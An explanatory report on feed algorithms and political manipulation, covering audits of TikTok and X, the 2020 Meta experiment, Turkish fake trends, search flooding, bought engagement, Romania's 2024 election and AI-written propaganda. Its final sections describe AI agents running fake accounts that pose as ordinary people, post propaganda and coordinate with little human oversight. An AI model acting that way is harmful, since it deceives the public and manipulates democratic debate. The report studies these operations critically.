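TikTok may not have learned the accounts' politics at all. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which used 25 test accounts, found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to produce meaningful political personalization. If the training had no effect and TikTok showed every account 55 Republican videos for every 45 Democratic ones, Republican accounts would get 55% of their political videos from their own side and Democratic accounts would get 45%. The same kind of asymmetry would then appear without any personalization. The experiments are therefore better evidence that TikTok's political mix leaned Republican than that TikTok treated Republican and Democratic users differently.

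The lean might also reflect which videos were available. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), identified 75 Republican-aligned and 56 Democratic-aligned channels in its data. Among the 50 largest on each side, the Republican channels usually had more followers and likes. The team built 48 models to check whether popularity could explain the skew, using measures such as likes, comments, shares and follower counts. The actual skew was larger than any of them predicted, but the models didn't include watch time, which TikTok also uses to choose videos. The training videos differed too, since the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

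Not all platforms lean the same way. The same laboratory had earlier found that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X's algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the US in 2023 was more conservative content. In another country, the same system could lean left. This is a plausible explanation of the audits' results, but the audits cannot rule out a deliberate choice by a company, because they measure only the system's output.

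### What seven weeks did to opinions

When the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues began, 3,759 participants were using X's default algorithmic feed and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment split each group roughly in half. The table shows the survey answers at the end of the experiment, in percent.

| Answer | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
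|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched ended up about five to seven points more conservative on each question than those who stayed. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third as large or nearly twice as large.

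This shift is small for one person, but considerable for seven weeks of using an app slightly differently. It seems to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. The switchers also used X more. At the end, 82% said they used it at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

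The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. The combined estimate for the two was close to zero and precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to shift. However, a separate trial on X did change people's feelings about parties by moving hostile partisan posts up or down in their feeds.

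Random assignment is the strongest part of this evidence. The main weakness is that the experiment ran in the summer of 2023, when Musk had owned the company for less than a year and was about a year from endorsing Trump. X has since rebuilt the ranking system. The experiment shows that a feed algorithm can shift opinions, but not which way X's current algorithm shifts them, if it does. It included only people who used X at least several times a month, and the effect is probably smaller for those who rarely open it.

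### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

Turning the algorithm off had no such effect. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one gave almost the same answers as those who stayed. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so an effect of 0.12 should have been easier to detect.

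Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that this change lasts after people switch the algorithm off. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also followed more conservative activists, but not more liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so those accounts' posts kept appearing in their feeds.

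The researchers checked this by comparing the two groups' chronological feeds, which contain only posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm than in those of people who had never switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The check relies on the minority who ran the browser extension, but it is a suitable test because ranking can't directly affect a chronological feed.

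Another possibility is that the two groups already differed. The 24% who used the chronological feed had chosen it. They were a little older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for serious news. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each group, but not between them. Someone who turned off an algorithm because they dislike being steered might react differently than other users would when an experiment turns it back on.

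Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the participants so that the two groups matched in age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that this can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Their own explanation gets some support from the participants' answers. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm answered much like people who had been using it all along, as if they had caught up. But this comparison, too, is between groups that weren't randomly assigned. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it, then off again, to see whether their opinions returned to where they started.

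### The Meta experiment of 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feeds and attitudes came from Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with the platforms' owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed and left the rest on the usual algorithm.

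People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, however, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties had not changed significantly.

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose the algorithm. Losing it had no effect on X either, but the X experiment suggests that many readers went too far in concluding from such results that feed algorithms don't affect politics. If years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom people followed and what they believed, three months without ranking might not undo it. Ranking also reduced political content on Facebook and Instagram but increased it on X, so turning ranking on may well have different effects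 there.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected more specifically that the comparison group's algorithm changed during the experiment. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content had a 40.9% smaller share in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about 24% during roughly the same period, probably because of the emergency changes.

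For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's count by 24% for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown roughly 78, still fewer than the chronological feed but by a much smaller margin. The true correction could be smaller, since the changes covered only about seven of the thirteen weeks. The estimate is also uncertain because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from sources with at least two reports against them.

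Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess and colleagues, in their reply, agreed that readers shouldn't apply their results to algorithms Facebook used at other times, but maintained that their overall conclusions stand. They also noted that they had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

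The reply is partly fair, because the paper did describe a comparison with the algorithm of the time, and random assignment still makes that comparison valid. But the finding on attitudes is now narrower too. For about half the experiment, people on the algorithmic feed were using a version that Meta had deliberately made calmer. Their attitudes are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of the ordinary version, which Facebook brought back in March 2021.

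Even a clean result of this kind could miss effects that matter over time. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization in the US, although it finds other reasons to doubt that it has. It puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization nationally has risen by 1.1 standard deviations. If there were an effect of 0.03 and it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 1.1 in about four and a half years. Nobody knows whether such effects build up, fade or level off, and an experiment lasting a few months can't show which.

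Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment also couldn't capture how the algorithm influences what people post. Politicians, journalists and activists learn what the algorithm promotes and write accordingly. People who switch to a chronological feed still read those posts, so comparing the two feeds would miss any effect the posts have on both groups.

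## How do bots and coordinated accounts get content selected?

Some people use bots and coordinated accounts to fake reactions to posts, whereas a politician who writes angrier posts because the feed promotes them still needs real people to react. What they have to fake depends on where they want a post to appear. Trending lists pick up phrases whose use suddenly rises. Search pages show posts that match the search term, often newest first. Feeds select posts based on signs that users want them and on who posted them.

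### Fake trends in Turkey

In September 2018 the hashtag #SuriyelilerDefolsun, Turkish for "Syrians get out", reached Twitter's trending list in Turkey. The press discussed it widely, and several academic studies treated it as something the public had started. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) showed that centrally controlled accounts had pushed the hashtag onto the list and then deleted their posts. This made it a fake trend, meaning a topic that reaches a trending list mainly through coordinated inauthentic activity.

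The researchers call this method ephemeral astroturfing. An attack takes a few minutes. A single operator uses several hundred accounts to post messages containing the phrase, all at about the same time. The rest of each message is random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which seem to be enough to get it past the spam filters. The accounts then delete the messages, usually within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes from recent posts but didn't check whether those posts still existed, so the deleted ones counted.

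This method works well with a new phrase because its usual count is zero, so a few hundred posts are a huge rise. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes a February 2023 attack in which 200 accounts posted a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, all within one minute. The slogan trended first in Turkey and eighth worldwide. Many accounts also faked their locations, probably to make a phrase look popular across the country. Among the accounts that Elmas and colleagues tracked, those that posted from more than one place appeared to travel an average of 24,582 km a week.

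Deleting the posts helped the attackers in several ways. Many of the accounts belonged to real people who had been hacked, and an owner who opened the app an hour later saw nothing odd. Other users had nothing to report as spam. Anyone who clicked on the trend found an almost empty page, so the client could post there and be the first result. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), a study of manipulated hashtags in Turkey and India, notes that real users who came across these nearly empty Turkish trends added posts of their own. A researcher who collected the posts a day later would have found only the genuine ones.

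Some fake trends advertised a service that offered free followers and took users' Twitter passwords. Elmas and colleagues signed up a new account to observe the scheme from the inside. Over six months, the account posted 563 messages containing phrases that were about to trend, and quickly deleted them.

This showed the team what to look for in an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They sorted several thousand trends by hand and then wrote a rule for detecting fakes. A trend counted as fake if the archive held at least four deleted random-word messages about it, equivalent to about 400 on all of Twitter, and if the accounts had deleted more than 45% of all such messages. On trends set aside for testing, the rule found 98.9% of the fakes and raised no false alarms. It worked this well only because the attackers left such a peculiar trace, and it would miss a fake trend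 built from sensible sentences or one whose posts stayed up.

The rule found 32,895 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving 108,682 accounts. These trends used 19,485 different phrases, as some phrases trended on more than one day. For a smaller set of trends from the summer of 2019, the team knew the exact time each one reached the list. In at least 90.6% of these cases, the attack created the trend from nothing rather than boosting a topic people were already discussing. The fake trends typically reached the list within about five minutes, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

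Fake trends made up at least 47% of the top five trends in Turkey, 27% of the top ten, and, measured over the whole four years, 6.6% of the top fifty. Attackers targeted the highest places, presumably because few people read further down the list. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) repeats the 47% as a share of all local trends, but it applies only to the top five. The figures for the top five and top ten come from eleven weeks that began just before a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, and the daily share peaked at 68% four days before that vote. The shares might have been lower in an ordinary summer. However, the true shares for those weeks were probably higher than reported, because a 1% sample misses some attacks. On Twitter's worldwide list, attacks from Turkey accounted for about 20% of the top ten.

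Only 802 of the 6,566 phrases that attackers pushed in 2019 were political. Another 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mainly for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals to the government, for instance from food engineers who wanted jobs. ÇiftlikBank, a Ponzi scheme that posed as a farming company, used fake trends 29 times. One group of accounts pushed 80 slogans for the main opposition party and 80 for the ruling party, so its operators were probably selling a service rather than campaigning.

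The researchers examined 1,031 of the accounts that were still active and found that 486 seemed to belong to real people who were using them at the same time. Some of these people supported the opposition in their own posts, while the deleted messages from their accounts expressed love for President Erdoğan. The researchers reached 13 of the owners. Some didn't know what was happening. Others knew but felt helpless, or thought it hardly mattered because the messages were deleted immediately. Twitter couldn't ban such accounts without punishing the victims.

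Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks after the first report, and after the second said it would forward the report to the relevant team. The attacks were still happening in February 2021. In 2023 Elmas saw them in Brazil and the United States as well as Turkey, and had by then counted 212,000 accounts involved, although Twitter had several times removed thousands at once. Nobody seems to have published a later test, so it isn't known whether X still counts deleted posts. Other platforms may not have the same flaw. Reddit, for example, ranks threads by their current votes, so withdrawn votes should stop counting.

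### Burying posts in search results

The Turkish attackers cleared a results page so that their client's post would stand out. Flooding instead fills the page so that nobody finds the posts that matter. If a search shows the newest matches first, a post stays visible only until enough newer ones push it down.

Suppose people post 20 times an hour about a demonstration in their city, and a search for the city shows the newest posts first, ten to a screen. The first screen covers the last half hour. If a network of accounts adds 980 junk posts an hour that mention the city, the first screen covers only 36 seconds. One result in fifty is now about the demonstration, so a reader has to scroll through about five screens to find one. The junk can bury these posts without persuading anyone or mentioning the demonstration. The real posts are all still there, and their authors may not realize that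 hardly anyone can find them.

In November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, Twitter users who searched for the cities' names in Chinese got page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling. There is no public proof of who was behind the advertisements, or that they were meant to hide news of the protests. Many users suspected the Chinese government, but spam of this kind had been common on Twitter before the protests.

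### Bought reactions and inflated view counts

Manipulators can buy engagement to influence a feed. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre that tests platforms' defences, describes commercial manipulation as inexpensive and easy to obtain. In an experiment it reported in January 2026, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 units of fake engagement on seven platforms.

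An early lead brings in real reactions even if somebody bought it. Two equally appealing posts might each have 10 likes after 100 views, on a platform that divides the next 1,000 views in proportion to likes. If somebody buys 30 likes for one post, it has 40 of the 50 likes and gets 800 of the views. If one in ten viewers likes the post they see, it gains 80 real likes and the other post gains 20. The fake share of its likes falls from three quarters to one quarter, which makes the purchase harder to spot.

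On X, fake reposts are more promising than fake likes because a repost can show a post to the reposting account's followers. But a repost from an account without followers reaches nobody, so stolen accounts with real followers are more useful than new ones.

View counts are an even weaker way to influence what gets selected, as the Russian-linked Matryoshka network showed before the November 2026 US midterms. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, named the network after the Russian nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), at least eight posts appeared on X on 11 and 12 September, each with two videos bearing CNN's logo in which celebrities seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats.

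Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that the operators used bots to inflate view counts on fake videos. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) adds Bloomberg's finding that a clip could reach up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising. The posts had almost no likes or reposts.

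In a real audience of 200,000 people, some would like the clip, and the views would tail off gradually as reposts brought it to new users. The network has also made the opposite mistake. The Odessa Journal, summarizing research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, mentions TikTok videos with ten times as many likes as views.

The fake views probably did little for the clips' ranking, since X's published formula doesn't count views. They could even hurt a post by pushing it past the 1,000-view limit for the places X reserves for small accounts. The fake views were more likely meant to impress people. A user may take a clip with 200,000 views for important news, a journalist may report that it went viral, and whoever pays the operators may be pleased.

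The real audience seems to have been small. *Mother Jones* put it at a few thousand users for one post, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an AI-written digest of press coverage. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the missing likes. Before the 2024 election, DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) examined similar fake news clips, none of which had reached 7,000 views despite signs of artificial amplification. Anyone who trusted the view counter would see a rise from 7,000 to 200,000 as a great success.

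Large counts aren't necessarily fake, though. On 20 October 2026 another network, which researchers call Storm-1516 and link to Russian military intelligence, spread videos on X with baseless accusations against James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate. One post got more than 1.3 million views, but it isn't possible to tell from the count how many came from people. Meduza also reports that two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign against candidates in the midterms, citing a classified US report that outsiders cannot check.

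Matryoshka sometimes uses the audiences of major news outlets instead of faking one. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes a pattern in which one bot posts a fake clip and another links to it in the comments under the outlets' posts. The outlets' readers can then find the clip even if it doesn't rank well on its own.

### Paid influencers

An influencer's followers, likes and comments are real, so a search for fake engagement will find nothing, even if the influencer hides that somebody paid for the message.

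Paid performers don't need their own followers if the feed shows their videos to people who don't follow them. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on a business built on "ghost creators", whose nearly identical, sensationalized videos attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers. The business makes money from political division, so there may be no party or government behind it. A viewer who hears the same complaint from five different people could still easily mistake it for five independent opinions.

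### Romania's presidential election of 2024

Influencers, volunteers and suspicious accounts all played a part in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right admirer of Vladimir Putin who was barely known a year earlier, won the first round on 24 November. His campaign relied heavily on TikTok, where he had more than 450,000 followers and five million likes, according to the news agency AFP (Ozerkan, 2024). VSquare, an investigative news site, reports that Romania has nine million TikTok users, nearly half of the adult population. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

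Georgescu's own account can't explain all of this attention. According to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), the account posted 29% fewer videos in November than in October, yet the campaign's twelve biggest hashtags had 1.4 billion views in total. That total includes views outside Romania, and a video with three of the hashtags may count three times, so the audience was probably much smaller than the total suggests.

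Some of the help came from real supporters, who coordinated mainly on Telegram and Discord. DFRLab considers the coordination on Telegram central to the campaign's reach, but points out that political coordination isn't inherently illegal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that Romania's intelligence service also found more than 25,000 TikTok accounts that were created years earlier but started posting only two weeks before the election. TikTok said that a mix of bots and people ran the accounts behind the posts. Old accounts have an advantage because a platform that looks for newly created accounts will not notice them.

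The influencers worked less directly. About 130 of them received a script and made videos about the qualities a future president should have. The name "Călin Georgescu" then appeared in the comments. Euronews (2024) reports that some of the influencers posted it themselves, whereas Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok*, which is sceptical of the official account, says his supporters did. Either way, viewers heard a familiar person describe the ideal president and could find Georgescu's name in the comments. The comments probably also counted as engagement and helped the videos spread.

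#### What officials alleged

Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence released declassified intelligence documents two days before the annulment. According to Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the documents show that one account paid $381,000 to influencers who promoted Georgescu, although he had said his campaign had no funding. EDMO (2025) adds that the money went through FameUp, a platform that pays influencers, in October and November 2024. EDMO names a Romanian, Bogdan Peșchir, and a firm of South African origin, FA Agency, among the funders.

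The documents were vaguer about who had planned the campaign. The intelligence services thought a skilled digital marketing firm was probably behind it, and one document suggested that a "state actor" might have coordinated the accounts' activity. The Wilson Center, citing a Politico analysis, says the documents strongly suggest Russian interference but don't state it directly. According to Truthdig, they blamed Russia without supplying evidence. Russia denied interfering, and TikTok called concerns about its own role "inaccurate and misleading", as Context reported.

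#### Who paid

Later in December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the scripted campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a centre-right, pro-EU party that had its own candidate. The PNL had paid for the campaign through a company called Kensington Communications. According to *The TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal*, a BBC report, the party says somebody hijacked its campaign to support Georgescu. Cenusa (2024), in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, argues that the PNL was trying to knock out a rival and that the plan backfired. The payment is consistent with both explanations, because it shows who hired the influencers but not why Georgescu's name appeared under their videos.

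Cenusa also writes that the tax investigation "exonerated the Kremlin", which goes too far. The scripted campaign had 2.4 million views, less than 0.2% of the hashtags' 1.4 billion. Even if the hashtag total is several times too high, a campaign of that size can't account for most of the attention Georgescu received, and the PNL's payment doesn't show who controlled the 25,000 accounts. Still, the finding damaged the official case, because the government had treated the scripted videos as part of a covert operation linked to Russia, and a mainstream Romanian party had paid for them.

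Peșchir was known as the "King of TikTok" for giving creators tokens they could exchange for cash. Police arrested him in March 2025. According to VSquare, prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery involving $879,000, but ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, says he had not been formally charged. ChainCatcher also reports his defence that he likes Georgescu and enjoys tipping creators with money he earned himself. Firstpost reports that some influencers have admitted taking money to promote Georgescu but say they learned about his background only after the first round. If the prosecutors are right about Peșchir, they have found an illegal domestic donor, but they would still have to show where his money came from to connect it with Russia.

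#### What remained unproven

By the middle of 2025, the public evidence still didn't show who had run the 25,000 accounts or how much Georgescu knew. It also didn't show that Russia had paid for or directed any part of the TikTok campaign. Prosecutors had charged Georgescu with six offences in February, none of them related to the campaign.

According to ChainCatcher's summary of the ruling, the judges objected to the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, and to campaign money whose sources Georgescu had not declared. Both objections could stand even if all the money had come from Romanians, so the decision didn't depend on whether Russia was involved.

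It's also unclear how many votes TikTok won him, since people could come across him elsewhere. Journalists at Context.ro found 18 websites that published articles in his favour in a coordinated way and distributed them through Facebook ads.

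## What do AI-generated content and AI agents add?

The Turkish attackers filled their posts with random dictionary words, and the scripted campaign in Romania needed about 130 influencers. Generative AI can now write sensible posts and invent people to post them. It makes content cheaper to produce and fake people more convincing, and it may let accounts coordinate and adapt without a person directing each step. There is good evidence that it makes content cheaper, but little evidence of accounts operating this independently.

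### Cheaper propaganda

DC Weekly belonged to a Russian influence operation but posed as an American news site, with journalists who didn't exist. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when the site started using AI. They had saved almost everything it published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November that year.

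Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News or Russian state media. The switch is easy to date because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and showing Democrats in a negative light. Other notes included a score for a story's importance, so the operators probably used AI to choose stories too.

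After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the preceding months. Comparing with the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped, would have exaggerated the effect. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff.

The operators also drew on a wider range of sources. Someone who copies stories has to find ones that already have the right slant, whereas a language model can add the slant to a neutral report. The researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this is weaker evidence. The measure averages how many topics each article mixes, so a site that covered 28 subjects in 28 single-subject articles would score zero.

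The researchers tested persuasiveness in a survey of 880 American adults, using ten articles from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Articles from both periods made readers much more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way. The AI text was therefore about as persuasive as text people had written for partisan outlets, and it was produced at more than twice the volume. But the participants had agreed to read the articles, so the test couldn't measure how many people would have come across them on their own.

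Most of the articles were probably there as background. DC Weekly's main use was narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story, spreading it through intermediaries and letting real users repeat it without knowing its source. The site helped launder more than a dozen such stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. A steady flow of ordinary-looking articles made the site seem like a real newspaper to anyone who checked the story's source. The study doesn't test whether the yacht story would have spread as well from a site with fewer articles.

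Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the yacht story to Storm-1516. In the first quarter of 2026, the network produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) cites Microsoft's count of more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the same quarter. Bloomberg identified only about 190 different stories since August 2023, so many of the videos must have been versions of the same story, unless the two counts are based on different definitions of the network.

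AI may not be the main reason for the doubling. Several dozen of the fakes targeted Hungary, which was about to vote, and more than 25 concerned Armenia, which had an election in June. Output had also already been growing. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted 18 Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany in the second half of 2025, up from 12 in the first half.

### AI content made for advertising income

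Cheap content can also be profitable with far fewer views. Suppose a page earns $1 in advertising for every 1,000 views. A post that a writer charges $20 for needs 20,000 views to break even, while one that AI produces for 10 cents needs only 100.

The difference in cost matters even more because success in a feed depends partly on luck, as it did for the songs in the Music Lab experiment. Suppose one post in 1,000 gets 200,000 views and the others get almost none. A thousand posts then earn $200. They would cost $20,000 if the writer produced them and $100 if AI did, so only the AI publisher makes a profit. This publisher doesn't need bots, because the feed shows each post to a few viewers and promotes the ones they react to, and those reactions are genuine. If the publisher is open about who runs the page, the operation isn't coordinated inauthentic behaviour, even if the posts are false.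 The "ghost creator" business that Tani described also depends on the feed to find an audience.

Other companies sell this kind of production to clients. The AI company Anthropic traced one such operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The operators used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. They sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Most of the articles drew little visible reaction, although Anthropic banned the account before the sites could build much of an audience.

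### More convincing fake people

Every covert network described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI. Some used it only to make profile photos, while others used it to produce text, pictures and video automatically. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with fictitious analysts and journalists. The network used AI to make their photos and videos of the same faces speaking to the camera.

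Hardly anyone noticed the network's accounts. It had spent around $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads, or at least $16 per follower, and had about 200 followers on each platform when Meta removed it. A believable face doesn't bring people to an account, though it may help once they are looking at it.

AI may be more useful for writing fake comments. Fake likes were easy to mass-produce before AI because they are all the same, but a hundred fake comments have to differ from each other and fit the post. A network based in Israel, which Meta thinks worked for several paying clients, had automated accounts write such comments under its main accounts' posts to make those accounts look popular and increase their reach. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, but some of those followers may be fake, and the figure doesn't show how many came because of the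 comments.

Anthropic also found a commercial platform that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X to manipulate Malaysian politics. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it, and its operators could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive. The platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for the fake accounts, but those numbers come from the sellers, who had a reason to make the service look effective.

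### The argument about AI swarms

In all these cases, people still decided what the accounts were for and much of what they did. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could take over most of that work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal. The accounts vary what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

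An ordinary botnet gains visibility by posting the same messages repeatedly, which also makes it easier to spot. Accounts in a swarm of AI agents could spend months discussing vegetables in a gardening group or matches in a football group before mentioning an election. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about manufactured consensus. If the same opinion appears in groups that seldom agree, readers may think that most people hold it and move towards it.

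This would work because agreement is only good evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and each person is 1.5 times as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. Ten people repeating it independently should raise the reader's estimate to about 86%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, together they deserve no more weight than one person, so the estimate should rise to 14% at most. Even a careful reader will count that one source ten times if the accounts look unconnected.

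Schroeder and colleagues distinguish what has been documented from what they expect. They list as documented the deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory experiments in which language models changed people's deeply held beliefs. They also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting training data for AI models will pick them up.

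The harms from swarms are projections, and the article calls them conditional. They are more likely where platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets they trust. Platforms might also respond to a flood of AI posts by favouring accounts with many followers. That would protect feeds from new fake accounts, but it would also reduce the reach of ordinary people's posts.

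Schroeder and colleagues seem to overestimate attackers when they suggest that swarms may run millions of small tests to find out which version of a message works best. An earlier version of the article, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), adds that the agents can't improve without measurable feedback, and that people will still steer them in the near term. Feedback requires real viewers. If 1% of viewers reply to one version and 1.2% to another, a standard test needs about 43,000 views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A million such tests would take 86 billion views. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2% takes only about 2,300 views of each version, but that is still far more than an account with 200 followers can expect.

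### Agents on real platforms

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reported the closest thing to a swarm so far. Groups in Iran, China and Israel used AI agents, which are software that can operate other programs and complete tasks on its own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, so no AI company could shut them off. Unnamed US officials said agents had handled every stage, including coordinating messages. People who knew about the campaigns described them as crude.

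A longer reprint of the story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reports that the Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers and posed as ordinary Americans. Meta removed what is probably the same network, which had 79,400 followers on Instagram, claimed to be based in American cities and tagged real journalists and politicians. But the network consisted of 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and Meta says only that AI generated some of its content. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the claim that this network ran itself depends on what the officials said.

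One of the Israeli cases offers clearer evidence that agents were used, though their purpose is less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. The company denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and given AI agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents wrote comments to boost engagement. Sellek said they had little success, but a company accused of running influence campaigns has reason to play down its results.

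According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, the parts of a swarm already exist, but nobody has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Under the study's definition, people who use AI to manage many accounts are not a swarm, so most of the operations Meta and Anthropic describe don't qualify.

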